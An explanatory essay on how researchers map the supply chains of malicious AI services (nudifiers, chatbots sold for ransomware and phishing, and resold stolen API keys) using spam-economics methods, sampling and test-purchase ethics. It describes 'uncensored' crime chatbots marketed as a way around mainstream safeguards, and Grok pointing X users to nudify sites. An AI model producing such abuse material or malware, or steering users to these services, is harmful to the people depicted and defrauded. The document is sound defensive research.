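# Mapping the supply chains of malicious AI services with the methods of cybercrime economics

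## What malicious AI services are and how their trade can be mapped

A malicious AI service is a business or tool that relies on an AI model, is offered to others, and is used mainly for harm. Such services have names, prices and advertisements, and their sellers need customers, so researchers can study them much like any small online trade. Academics and security firms repeatedly describe three kinds: nudifiers, chatbots sold for crime, and stolen access to commercial models resold at a discount.

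### Three kinds of service

A nudifier is a website, app or bot that uses AI to make sexual images of a real person from an ordinary photograph. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that DeepNude, an early nudifier from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users and could not produce images of men, because its training data held only images of women. Newer nudifiers require no technical skill. The customer uploads a yearbook picture or a photo from social media and has a fake nude within minutes. Some of these apps reached the mainstream app stores. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 of them, according to Tate (2026) in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*.

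Chatbots sold for crime promise help with fraud and hacking that mainstream chatbots refuse to give. A recent example is MessiahGPT. Its seller markets it to criminals as an "uncensored" service for writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), other malware and phishing kits, the security firm Trellix told Ticong (2026) in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT для плохих парней* that it costs eight dollars a month. These are advertised terms, and someone would have to subscribe and test the service to learn whether it produces working ransomware.

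Resold stolen access is less familiar. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let paying customers reach their models through an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who holds the key can run up charges on that account. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that a service called Jet Night offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a single day and reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Mandiant also noticed a division of labour, in which some criminals steal the credentials and others, whom Google calls "LLM Mixers", run gateways that pool the stolen access and resell it.

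Theft is only one way to get cheap access. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) summarises a study by the login company Okta, which found that some sellers open fake accounts in bulk, collect the free credits that cloud companies give new customers, and send their own customers' requests through those accounts. Okta saw discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on the black market as a whole.

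The three kinds overlap. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security firm Bitsight found an automated hacking tool, sold in criminal forums, that runs on stolen AI keys. Resold access also fits the definition less well than the other two kinds. A nudifier has hardly any harmless use, whereas someone who buys a cheap unlimited plan may only want help with a spreadsheet. In that case the harm comes from the theft and falls on whoever is billed for the usage.

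### Why researchers look at the suppliers

Most efforts against such services target the image, app or website that people can see. Ding and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, since another app soon replaces the one removed. Researchers on email spam had faced a similar problem some twenty years earlier. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, described it in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011). By 2006 he and his colleagues had had plenty of technical success against large-scale attacks, but this had not made the world safer. Savage was then reading a history of the war on drugs, in which attempts to reduce supply failed because the authorities understood so little about the economics of distribution. He thought his own field was in the same position, because it knew how the attacks worked but had little idea how the attackers made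 money.

His group therefore began to study spammers as businesses. The fullest result was *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. Its central idea is the value chain, which is all the resources a seller needs to turn an advertisement into money, from the first click to the payment. A spammer owns very few of the stages, or links, in this chain. He needs a domain name, a server, a way to take card payments and somebody to ship the goods, and he gets most of these from other firms, many of which also have thousands of honest customers.

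A defender can use that dependence. A seller who loses a supplier has to pay for a replacement and misses sales while he looks for one. Levchenko and colleagues reasoned that an intervention hurts most at a chokepoint, a link where few suppliers serve many services and a lost supplier is slow or expensive to replace. Almost 40 per cent of the spam-advertised domains in their data came from a single registrar, NauNet, but a spammer it turned away could easily go elsewhere, because there were roughly 900 accredited registrars at the time and a domain cost less than a dollar in bulk. By contrast, a merchant account, which a seller needs in order to accept cards, took days or weeks of checks to obtain, and just three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods.

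There is some evidence that sexual deepfake sites are exposed in the same way. Mr.DeepFakes, which hosted such videos and a forum for the people who made them, had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025. Its operators blamed data loss and a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. They did not name the provider, and the explanation is their own, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the supply chain failed.

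### One order, from the email to the parcel

Levchenko and colleagues divide the spam value chain into three stages. Advertising covers everything that gets a person to click. Click support is the infrastructure that takes the click to a working shop. In realization, the seller collects the money and delivers the goods. They illustrate the stages with one order from a shop called Pharmacy Express.

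On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, delivered an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site". It contained a linked picture of pills with their prices. This was the entire advertising stage, which most anti-spam companies focused on.

Click support began when the recipient clicked. The browser first looked up a domain name, which someone had bought nine days earlier from a Russian domain registrar, a company that sells domain names and can suspend them. The lookup went to a machine in China, which directed the browser to a web server in Brazil. Companies that rent out such servers and connect them to the internet are called hosting providers. The server returned the Pharmacy Express storefront, one of the brands of Mailien, a Russian affiliate programme. An affiliate programme pays outsiders a commission for each paying customer they bring, in this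 trade typically 30 to 50 per cent of the sale. Spammers in this arrangement sold no pills themselves, and Savage calls modern spam "basically outsourced advertising".

The order began the realization stage, which covers payment and delivery. The checkout button took the customer to a separate payment site, on a server in Turkey, which collected card details and a postal address and returned an order number. A payment processor connects a shop's checkout to the card system, and an acquiring bank receives card payments on the merchant's behalf. The acquiring bank here was Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. The customer then received an email with a tracking number. The tablets arrived ten days later in an envelope whose postal markings identified the sender as PPW, a supplier in Chennai, India.

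So one small order drew on suppliers in at least six countries, and a spam filter would have touched only the first step.

### The chain for an AI service

The same exercise works for an AI service, though some links differ. The customer's path has six links: discovery, the site or app, sign-in, payment, generation and delivery.

People find nudifiers through search engines, social media advertisements, app stores or referral links that earn someone a reward. Criminal chatbots rely more on forums. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Luciferus is sold by subscription on a hacking forum as an alternative to getting around the safeguards of ChatGPT or Claude. The site or app needs a domain and a host, as Pharmacy Express did, and often a content delivery network (CDN), a company that relays a site's traffic through its own servers and so hides where the site is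 hosted. Unlike the pill buyer, the customer then signs in, often with an account from a large technology company. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudifier websites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of the sites and that Google's sign-in button worked on 53.

Customers still pay by card or in cryptocurrency. A backend model, the AI model behind the service's brand name, then produces the image or text, which appears on the customer's screen. A reseller such as Jet Night doesn't brand a separate product, because its customers want the commercial model itself. If Google is right about the keys Jet Night uses, someone else is billed for what the model produces.

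A nudifier's supply chain differs from the pharmacy's in that nothing is shipped. Levchenko and colleagues compared senders, pill shapes and lot numbers in the parcels they received to tell when two shops used the same supplier. For counterfeit software, which buyers downloaded, they compared the files. These were identical bit for bit within a store brand but differed between affiliate programmes. A nudifier makes a new image for each customer, so two purchases from the same system will not match.

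The second difference is that an AI service needs a model and the computers to run it, whereas Pharmacy Express needed a firm in Chennai to hold pills and post them. An operator who passes requests to a commercial model can lose his supply whenever the company closes the account, while one who runs a freely available model on rented machines doesn't depend on a model company. Some sellers of stolen access already plan for bans by promising a free replacement when the AI company bans the first account, as 龙 relates in *黑客盯上AI“金矿* from a *Financial Times* interview with Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist.

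Spam researchers judged that pill suppliers were probably plentiful and saw no clear chokepoint there. It is less clear whether the suppliers of AI services are a chokepoint, though Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, found only eight backend models in use among 212 criminal chatbot services. Nudifiers are harder to trace to their suppliers because their sites advertise AI without naming the model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that links the sites to the models.

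### What an outsider can see

Each link in the supply chain leaves some traces in public and others in company files. Outside researchers work from the public traces and usually have to infer the rest. Police can demand the files if the company is within their reach.

| Link | Open to an outside researcher | Open only to companies and police |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search results, advertisements, app-store pages, forum posts | Who paid for an advertisement and how many people clicked it |
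| Site or app | Web pages, domain records, the name of the CDN | The hosting customer's details, server logs |
| Sign-in | The login buttons on the page | The account holders and their number |
| Payment | The checkout page and the methods it accepts | Bank records, other customers' payments |
| Generation | The output, with whatever hints it gives about the model | The account or key behind each request |
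| Delivery | What a researcher's own order brings | What everybody else received |

A researcher can learn a little more by making a test purchase, a small order placed to see who processes the payment and what arrives. Every card payment carries a 23-digit reference number that identifies the merchant's acquiring bank, and the buyer's card issuer can supply it. Savage's group used these numbers to learn which banks received the money from pill sales, after a long search for an issuer willing to share the data.

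Operators' mistakes also help researchers. Poison Claude, a service in the Okta study, reportedly sells cheap access to Anthropic's models by exploiting Amazon cloud credits. Its operator had misconfigured a programming interface, which let Okta's researchers observe almost 900 active users. Normally only the operator can see how many customers a service has.

Forum posts need more caution than the other public traces because they are advertisements. Levchenko and colleagues recount a dispute over early studies that estimated the size of the underground economy by adding up the goods on offer. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio objected that such sums confuse claimed losses with real ones, and suspected that few sellers in those markets earned much. The same doubt applies to posts that promise ransomware from a chatbot for eight dollars a month.

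Companies see more of the trade, but each sees only its own part. Mandiant learns of a stolen key when a victim calls for help, and it can then read that victim's logs and bills. It can't see the mixer's customer list or thefts that nobody has noticed, and it publishes only some of what it knows. An outsider can find Jet Night's price but can't check Google's belief about the keys without the records Google relied on.

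## Choosing which services to study and how closely to engage with them

Nobody keeps a register of malicious AI services, so researchers who study the trade have to compile their own list. How they compile it determines which services they count and what they can say about the ones they missed. They also have to decide how closely to engage with each service. They can learn something from a nudifier's public records, more from its checkout page and still more by paying, but each step brings them closer to helping the operator or breaking the law.

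### Building the list

The easiest way to start is with an existing list. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, asked non-governmental organisations for the nudifiers they knew of, then searched Google for articles ranking the "top" nudifying apps. They stopped after three articles, when further reading turned up no new names. This gave them 24 websites, 20 of which were still online at the time of their final analysis in July 2024.

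Such articles are easy to find. When Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, typed a search term into Google, overview pages of nudifiers appeared among the first results. But these pages also promote the sites they discuss, and *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that most nudifiers run affiliate programmes with commissions of up to 50 per cent. A list taken from ranking articles probably over-represents services that pay for promotion.

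Keyword searches find more services. For *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for a set of terms around "nudify", "undress" and "deepfake". They then followed the links on the pages they found, a technique called snowball sampling. They also ran the terms through two social media monitoring tools and collected the external links from matching posts. An analyst opened each candidate site to confirm that it could make sexual images, which produced a list of 181 websites.

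To find services that sell to criminals, researchers also have to search hacking forums. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) studied booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock other sites or users offline. They found booters through search engines and forum advertisements and bought from the 15 that forum users praised most. This method favours established sellers, and the team did not claim to cover the whole trade. Sampling criminal chatbots by reputation will introduce the same bias, and some of the praise may come from the sellers themselves.

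App store searches return different results on different days. In late 2025, Offlimits found no app made specifically for nude images in Apple's or Google's store. In March 2026 ISD found such apps readily, but by June the same search terms no longer brought them up. Yet San Francisco sent letters about 13 such apps in July. An empty result shows only that those search terms found nothing that day, and an app disguised as an ordinary photo editor may not come up at all.

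Advertising libraries can supply names that a search engine misses. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, keeps a public archive of the advertisements on its platforms. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for nudifiers from 10 September 2025 onwards, all promoting a total of 11 tools.

Messaging channels need even more sorting. ISD collected 901 possible Telegram channels from web links in social media posts and chats, scored each against a list of nudification terms and had analysts classify them by hand. Only 148 were clearly or probably relevant, so counting every channel found would have overstated the total about sixfold. Another 58 were doubtful, mostly AI news channels that used the same words, and 695 were unrelated.

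### Deciding what counts, and counting it once

The next step is to write a rule for what belongs on the list. ISD's broad rule included face-swapping tools, video generators, clothes changers and general image editors if a user could upload a real person's photograph and get a sexual image back. It excluded AI companions and generators of fictional pornography. Some sites on its list may fall outside the definition of a nudifier used here, because a general editor with weak safeguards can have mostly honest customers.

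The choice of inclusion rule can change the results a great deal. ISD's ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in the three months to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Ten leading nudifiers that Indicator tracks received a little over 10 million in October 2025. These traffic figures are estimates, but a fivefold gap is too large for a few months' growth to explain. ISD's broader rule probably explains much of it.

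Gibson and colleagues set a narrower rule but made exceptions for two sites. One swapped faces, and at the other, human "experts" did the undressing with AI tools. The team kept both because people looking for a nudifier would come across them. That choice is reasonable, and because the team explained it, readers can allow for it. To check that the descriptions did not depend on who wrote them, two researchers went through the first ten sites separately. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect. One researcher then did the other ten alone.

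A rule can also exclude too much. Levchenko and colleagues, the spam researchers, selected shops using keywords such as drug and watch brands. To test the keywords, they manually checked the 675 largest groups of pages that the keywords had rejected and 1,000 more chosen at random, and found no missed shops.

Removing duplicates matters just as much, and the spam study shows how far it can shrink a count. Its sources supplied nearly a billion web addresses, of which 93 million were distinct. These used 17.8 million domains, but more than 13 million of those were junk that one botnet had sent out to spoil blacklists. Some 69,000 domains sold the drugs, replica goods and software that the team was studying. The team used a program to group pages with nearly the same content, then traced the resulting 1,039 groups to 45 affiliate programmes and store brands. Someone building a spam filter needs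 the list of 69,000 domains, but the 45 programmes and brands are the figure to use when counting the businesses behind the spam.

Nudifiers present the same problem in a newer form. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sell their best customers access through a programming interface, and several let buyers launch new sites under their own names and prices. Two sites that look like competitors may therefore be selling the same service. Careful researchers report the number of sites and the number of operators separately.

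Lists also go out of date quickly. Of ISD's 181 sites, 27 did not respond properly to its automated survey because they were down or blocked it. So researchers need to date each observation and save a copy at the time. Gibson's team had to retake its screenshots of four sites two months later, after an archiving mistake.

### What the nudifier samples can represent

In 2025, the investigative researcher Santiago Lakatos and his colleagues reviewed 85 websites for the publication Indicator. This sample falls between the other two in size, and the three suit different questions. The counts of sites using Amazon, Cloudflare and Google, mentioned earlier, come from the Indicator review.

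| Study | Sites | What the researchers did | Suited to | Poor guide to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | 20 | Went through each site from the opening page to closing the account, without paying | What an ordinary searcher in the United States sees: features, prices, consent rules | New and obscure sites |
| Lakatos | 85 | Reviewed each site by hand, inspected its source code and used outside data | How many commercial sites rely on a particular mainstream supplier | Apps and messaging bots |
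| ISD | 181 | Collected technical records automatically | The range of sites on the open web and the infrastructure they share | Narrowly defined nudifiers |
| ISD | 28 of the 181 | Examined payment pages and company details by hand | How payment and ownership work | The share of all sites that work this way |

A small sample of popular sites can cover many customers while missing most of the services. The busiest site on ISD's list had over 9 million of the list's roughly 40 million monthly visitors. So a study of 20 easily found nudifiers may describe what most customers see, but it is weaker evidence of how a new operator finds a host or a model. Gibson and colleagues present their counts, such as the 19 sites out of 20 that specialise in undressing women, as a description of those 20 only.

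ISD's methodology gives no rule for choosing the 28 sites it examined by hand, and analysts may have been drawn to the large or complicated ones. Its finding that at least four of the 28 accept Telegram's in-app currency shows that the practice exists, but not that a seventh of all nudifiers do the same.

Comparing these samples with older ones cannot establish that the market has grown. ISD compares its 181 sites with 34 providers that the research firm Graphika studied in 2023, and concludes that the market seems to have grown. That may be right, but ISD also searched more widely. An earlier ISD study covered 31 sites, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, but the difference does not show that the trade grew sixfold. To measure growth, researchers have to repeat the same search or follow the same sites. Indicator follows the same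 ten leading nudifiers, whose traffic rose by 4 per cent in six months.

Every sample in the table consists of websites, so a map based on them would miss people who make the images themselves and post them on forums. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 such items on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of the targets, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies, and the researchers interpret this as a shift from public figures to people whom the users know. But the earlier studies covered dedicated platforms and collections of models, so part of the difference may come from where the data were collected. A few people made many of the items on 4chan, and the most active produced 780. These producers also teach newcomers how to make the images.

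### Estimating how many services a list misses

Researchers can estimate how many services exist, including those they have not found, with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. It requires two lists of services compiled independently of each other.

Let n1 be the number of services on the first list, n2 the number on the second, and m the number that appear on both. N is the unknown total. If the lists are independent, a service's presence on one makes it no more likely to be on the other. The first list should then hold the same share of the second list as it holds of the whole market:

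m / n2 = n1 / N, and so N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, a researcher collects 120 nudifiers from search engines and 90 from advertising libraries, and 60 are on both lists. The search list therefore includes two-thirds of the services on the advertising list. If it also includes two-thirds of the market, the market has 120 × 90 / 60 = 180 services. The researcher has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 distinct services, so about 30 are missing from both lists.

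The result depends on the lists being independent, and lists of websites seldom are, because well-known sites tend to be on every list and obscure ones on none. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the market has 180 services, of which 60 are famous and 120 obscure. The first list has all the famous ones and half of the obscure ones, 120 in total. The second has all the famous ones and a quarter of the obscure ones, 90 in total. If the obscure services overlap only by chance, 15 of them are on both lists, so the overlap is 60 + 15 = 75 and the formula gives 120 × 90 / 75 = 144. The two lists together contain 135 services, so the researcher thinks that 9 are missing, when the true number is 45.

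Using the same search terms for both lists makes this worse. A site that advertises "AI photo magic" and never uses the word "undress" can't appear on either list, however many search engines the researcher tries. The formula estimates only how many services use those words. ISD's two search routes used the same starting terms, so their overlap would give a total that is too low. Comparing the lists from Gibson's study has a similar weakness, because the organisations that supplied names may have read the same ranking articles. When three articles in a row add nothing new, the researchers can be fairly sure they have the famous sites, but they have learned little about the others.

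Other mistakes push the estimate up. If a nudifier changes its domain and the researcher doesn't recognise it, the researcher will count too few matches. Missing 15 of the 60 matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 180 to 240. Lists that cover different parts of the trade, such as one of phone apps and one of Telegram bots, may hardly overlap and can produce a total that is far too high. The two lists should therefore come from the same weeks, cover the same kind of service and be compiled by different methods. Even then the result is a rough figure, and it is safest to publish it with the sizes of both lists and the overlap.

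### The ladder of engagement

Once researchers have a list of services, they can approach each one in steps: look at passive records, visit the site, register, go as far as the checkout, pay, and use the service. A study can stop at different steps for different services. Karami and colleagues monitored the payment accounts of 60 booters without paying them and bought from only 15.

The operator of a service usually can't tell when someone looks at passive records such as domain registrations, security certificates, advertising archives and traffic estimates. The Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), which is guidance for security firms on US federal criminal law, puts the legal risk of reading an open criminal forum at practically nil for someone who enters lawfully and doesn't reply. Using an invented identity is normally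 acceptable, but posing as a real person without permission can bring legal trouble.

Visiting a service's site leaves an entry in the operator's server logs. Scammers blocked the internet addresses of suspected security firms, so the spam researchers sent their automated browsers through intermediaries on many networks. An operator can use cloaking, which means showing suspected researchers a harmless page and customers the real service. Visits can also distress researchers, since 17 of the 20 nudifiers in Gibson's study displayed nude images of women on the opening page.

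Registering lets researchers see what customers see after signing in, but on ten of those 20 sites the researchers needed no account until they tried to buy something or make an image. To register, they used disposable email addresses that nobody could trace to them. Some criminal forums ask newcomers to supply malware or stolen data as proof that they are criminals. The Department of Justice warns that anyone who does so may be breaking the law, so a researcher should not go further with a forum that asks for this.

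A study often needs to go no further than the checkout. PayPal's payment page contains an identifier for the merchant's account, and Karami and colleagues wrote software that, for about six weeks, logged in, read the identifier from the page's code and left without paying. ISD's analysts also followed the payment route on 28 nudifiers as far as the processor without spending anything. However, some facts, such as the acquiring bank behind a card transaction, appear only after a real payment.

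Using the service is the closest form of engagement, because the researcher then runs the harmful product. Karami and colleagues hired booters to attack their own server, with their internet provider's agreement and on a connection that nobody else used. But the attacks bounced traffic off badly configured machines whose owners had not agreed. The team measured how much capacity this took and received no complaints. An hour-long attack revealed only about 20 per cent more of these machines than a one-minute attack, so the team advised later researchers to keep to one minute. It dropped its plan to test a booter called Lizard Stresser after learning that the service ran on a botnet, because hijacked computers would have carried out the attacks.

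Resold access to AI models poses the same difficulty, because a test request may be charged to a theft victim whom the researcher can't identify. According to the Department of Justice, people who buy back their own stolen data seldom face charges, but knowingly buying somebody else's without permission risks an investigation. For these services, observing the checkout page is much safer than testing the product.

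### Rules for test purchases

The fullest set of rules for buying comes from the spam study by Levchenko and colleagues, who decided what to order with their own legal advisers and the university's lawyers. The only medicines they bought were non-prescription and herbal products. They bought only software they already had a licence for, and they told the publisher what they were doing. They did not use anything they received, and they planned to destroy nearly all of it. They paid for each order with a separate prepaid card. They placed the order through an internet address near the delivery address so that it would pass the shops' fraud checks.

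Only 56 of the team's 120 attempted purchases went through to final payment. Nearly half of the failures came from one affiliate programme, where the researchers suspected that the volume of their orders had made them look like fraudsters. A study should therefore plan for several attempts per seller and spread them out.

The harder ethical question was whether to pay people who might be criminals. No affiliate programme received more than $277, and the team judged that what it would learn far outweighed the harm that such a sum could do. The booter study bought only the cheapest subscriptions, paid no booter more than $19 and spent less than $140 in all. The booter researchers added that nine of the booters probably lost more when their accounts were reported to PayPal than they had earned from the research.

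Researchers who limit their spending can still break US sanctions, which forbid payments to certain people and organisations. A buyer can face a civil penalty without having known who the seller was. The Department of Justice advises firms to check foreign sellers against the sanctions lists, write rules of engagement with their lawyers and keep records of why they acted as they did. It also suggests getting to know the local FBI office beforehand, because investigators may be unable to tell a researcher from a customer.

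Ethics boards did little to constrain these studies. American boards mainly review research on human subjects. The spam team's board decided that the purchases were outside its remit, and the booter team received an exemption. Lawyers and the researchers' own judgement set the limits instead. Gibson and colleagues describe a board's approval as "a starting point, not a finish line" for research on nudifiers.

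Neither Gibson's team nor ISD bought anything from a nudifier. ISD held that sending money to operators under study "could not be justified ethically or methodologically". The spam researchers argued that the sums they spent were small, but this doesn't fully answer ISD's objection. Herbal pills do no harm if someone destroys them, but credits on a nudifier exist to make images of abuse. A middle course is to buy the smallest bundle of credits and never use it. That would show who processes the payment without creating an image, though the operator would still receive a few dollars. It seems defensible where the checkout page doesn't identify the processor and knowing who it is could lead to action against the service.

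Researchers who don't use the services learn less about them. Gibson's team could list only the features that sites advertise, and ISD could not study the quality of the images, so neither study shows whether a given nudifier delivers what it sells.

### Images that researchers must not make

Whether to pay for a nudifier is a matter of judgement, but using one on a real person's photograph makes that person a victim, whatever the user's reason. It can also be a crime. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) explains that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. These offences are in sections 66E and 66F of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). A researcher who uses a nudifier on a stranger's photograph does what those sections describe.

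The newer *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting or supplying nudification tools. A research team will therefore need legal advice before building its own nudifier to study the method or passing a copy to colleagues.

Using a consenting colleague's picture also raises problems. Gibson and colleagues argue that nobody should have to supply their own photograph for testing, because a junior researcher may not feel free to refuse a supervisor. The uploaded picture could also leak or be used to train a future model. They are exploring AI-generated images of people instead, with the faces covered because an image model can reproduce a real person's features.

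ISD went further and refused to upload any picture, even of something that wasn't human, in case the operator used it for training. A few test pictures can hardly matter to sites with about 40 million visitors a month, so this objection seems weaker than the one about payment. Pictures of synthetic people seem to be the best available way to learn what a nudifier produces, provided that the researchers can also resolve the payment problem.

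Child abuse material rules out even that approach. The Department of Justice's guidance excludes forums that trade in it, because intentionally accessing such material is illegal in the United States. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess it, however it was produced, and *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement from the government's AI Security Institute, confirms that this includes material depicting entirely invented children. The people in synthetic test pictures must therefore be unmistakably adult, and nobody may upload a child's picture to test whether a nudifier would refuse it.

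This ban applied to AI developers and child protection groups too, so they had to rely on indirect checks of what a model could do. The UK has now made a narrow exception, which the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* calls a "Technology Testing Defence". It lets a minister permit chosen organisations to test models. The Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a program or service made for generating child abuse images. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, but they must prove it. The offence was not yet in force when the Act became law on 29 April 2026, the date given in MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

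American testers have less protection. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt testing from their own laws, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that these exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher quoted in the article, wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption for companies that test their models.

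Some tests avoid making an image. MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes one that feeds random data into an image model and tracks how the model's internal layers change the data. Researchers tried it on models with small add-on files that specialise them for a certain kind of image, and it identified every model adapted to produce child abuse material. The method requires the model's files, so it suits models that anyone can download, but not nudifiers that customers can reach only through a web page.

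Researchers can still read a website's rules. Gibson's team found that only seven of the 20 nudifiers it studied required the person in the photograph to be over 18, and all seven put this in the terms of service, where few customers would see it. The team collected this useful evidence about the danger to children without making an image.

Looking at the sites is hard on researchers. One site in the study showed well-known women in violent or extreme sexual scenes, and the first researcher to open it closed the computer at once. Others had physical reactions even though they had been warned. The team marked the site in red, let researchers hand over tasks, and paid for a therapist who held regular hours.

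Studies also differ in what they keep afterwards. ISD stored none of the intimate images its analysts came across. Gibson and colleagues kept screenshots of every site in a protected archive, which other researchers can apply to see. Applicants have to show who they are and why they need the material, and the team may forbid them to pass it on, publish the images or name the sites. Keeping no images protects the people depicted better, but an archive lets other researchers check the team's work. A written record of each site's features, without pictures, would be enough for most purposes.

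Gibson's team and Offlimits also left the sites' names out of their reports to avoid sending them customers, and the booter study shortened most names to three letters. That is sensible, but it makes the two-list estimate harder, because an outsider can't tell how many services two studies have in common unless the research teams share their lists privately.

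## Tracing how customers reach a service

Search engines, paid promoters and others that bring customers to nudifiers are suppliers that somebody could persuade to stop. A list of nudifiers does not show who these suppliers are, so outsiders have to identify them from several partial records, each of which misses different customers.

### Visits and their sources

Most public figures on website traffic come from analytics firms such as SimilarWeb. These firms track the browsing of a sample of people, called a panel, often through browser extensions and phone apps, and use other data to help scale the results up to the whole population. The method is adequate for sites with millions of visitors, but the panel may include no visitors to a small site. SimilarWeb had no traffic figures for 21 of the 181 websites on the list from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Some customers probably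 also use private browser windows, where extensions don't normally run.

The firms work out where visits came from by looking at the referrer, the address of the previous page, which a browser usually sends when someone follows a web link. For December 2025 to February 2026, ISD used SimilarWeb's estimates to break down by source the traffic to the ten largest sites on its list.

| Source | Visits | Share | What the category covers |
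|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Typed addresses, bookmarks and visits without a referrer |
| Search | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Unpaid search results |
| Referrals | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Web links on other websites, including ranking articles |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Web links on social platforms and messaging services |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Banners, images and videos |
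| Total | 161 million | | |

Email and paid search results together brought fewer than 12,000 visits. Of the social media visits, 1.82 million came from YouTube, 1.3 million from X, 691,000 from Reddit, 464,000 from Facebook and 391,000 from Instagram.

The "direct" category holds every visit whose source the firm can't identify, not just those from customers who typed in the address. Web links in phone apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp often open without a referrer, and any web page can instruct the browser not to send one. Returning customers also inflate the category. Someone who found a nudifier through a YouTube video in December and has since returned ten times by bookmark counts as one social media visit and ten direct ones.

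Direct visits outnumber social media visits by almost 15 to one. If one in 15 of those direct visits began on a social platform or in a chat, the true social media total would be about double ISD's figure. The table is therefore good evidence that search engines matter a lot, but weak evidence that social media matters little.

Redirects further obscure where visitors come from. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika study of how nudifiers promoted themselves between August 2025 and March 2026, describes Facebook advertisements that named a harmless-looking domain, which then redirected visitors to the real service. The service's statistics may record these visitors as direct traffic or as referrals from the intermediate domain, rather than as coming from an advertisement.

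The average for ten large sites can also be a poor guide to any one service. Crushmate got 90 per cent of its traffic from Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. Crushmate set up Facebook pages with AI-generated faces and bought advertisements for a series of new addresses that redirected to the same site. A new service has no returning customers and no place in the search results, so it may have to advertise to get its first visitors, while the ten largest sites can rely more on people who already know them.

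### Search results, ranking articles and hacked pages

Researchers study the search route by entering queries a customer might use and recording the results. ISD ran a string of 11 phrases such as "AI undressing apps" through Google, Bing and Yahoo. All three returned nudifiers on the first page, along with articles ranking such services, like those Offlimits had found on Google, including one on a website about crochet.

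App store search results depend on the searcher's location and history, so an audit of them should start with new accounts. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* describes how the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, did this for its report *Dangerous by Design*. It used new accounts to search the Apple and Google stores for seven terms, including "nudify", "deepfake" and "face swap". About 40 per cent of the apps it found could undress women. The stores also suggested searches that led to more such apps, and 404 Media reports that an advertisement for a nudifier was the top result in three of the Apple searches.

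An auditor has to test the apps as well as read their descriptions. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps, which present themselves as playful editing tools, and 109 of them could make nude deepfakes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Download counts are a weaker measure of demand for nude deepfakes when an app has more general uses. The apps in *Dangerous by Design* had 483 million downloads. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), researchers posing as a 13-year-old boy reached 135 apps with 5.5 billion downloads. Most people who downloaded these apps probably wanted an ordinary photo or video editor.

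Where someone asks a chatbot about a malicious service can matter as much as how they word the request. ISD asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps and all six refused, including Grok, which also answers users on X. However, Patane saw Grok name such services and link to their websites when X users replied to a picture of a woman and asked which app had made it. ISD's test was sound within its limits, but it did not cover this setting.

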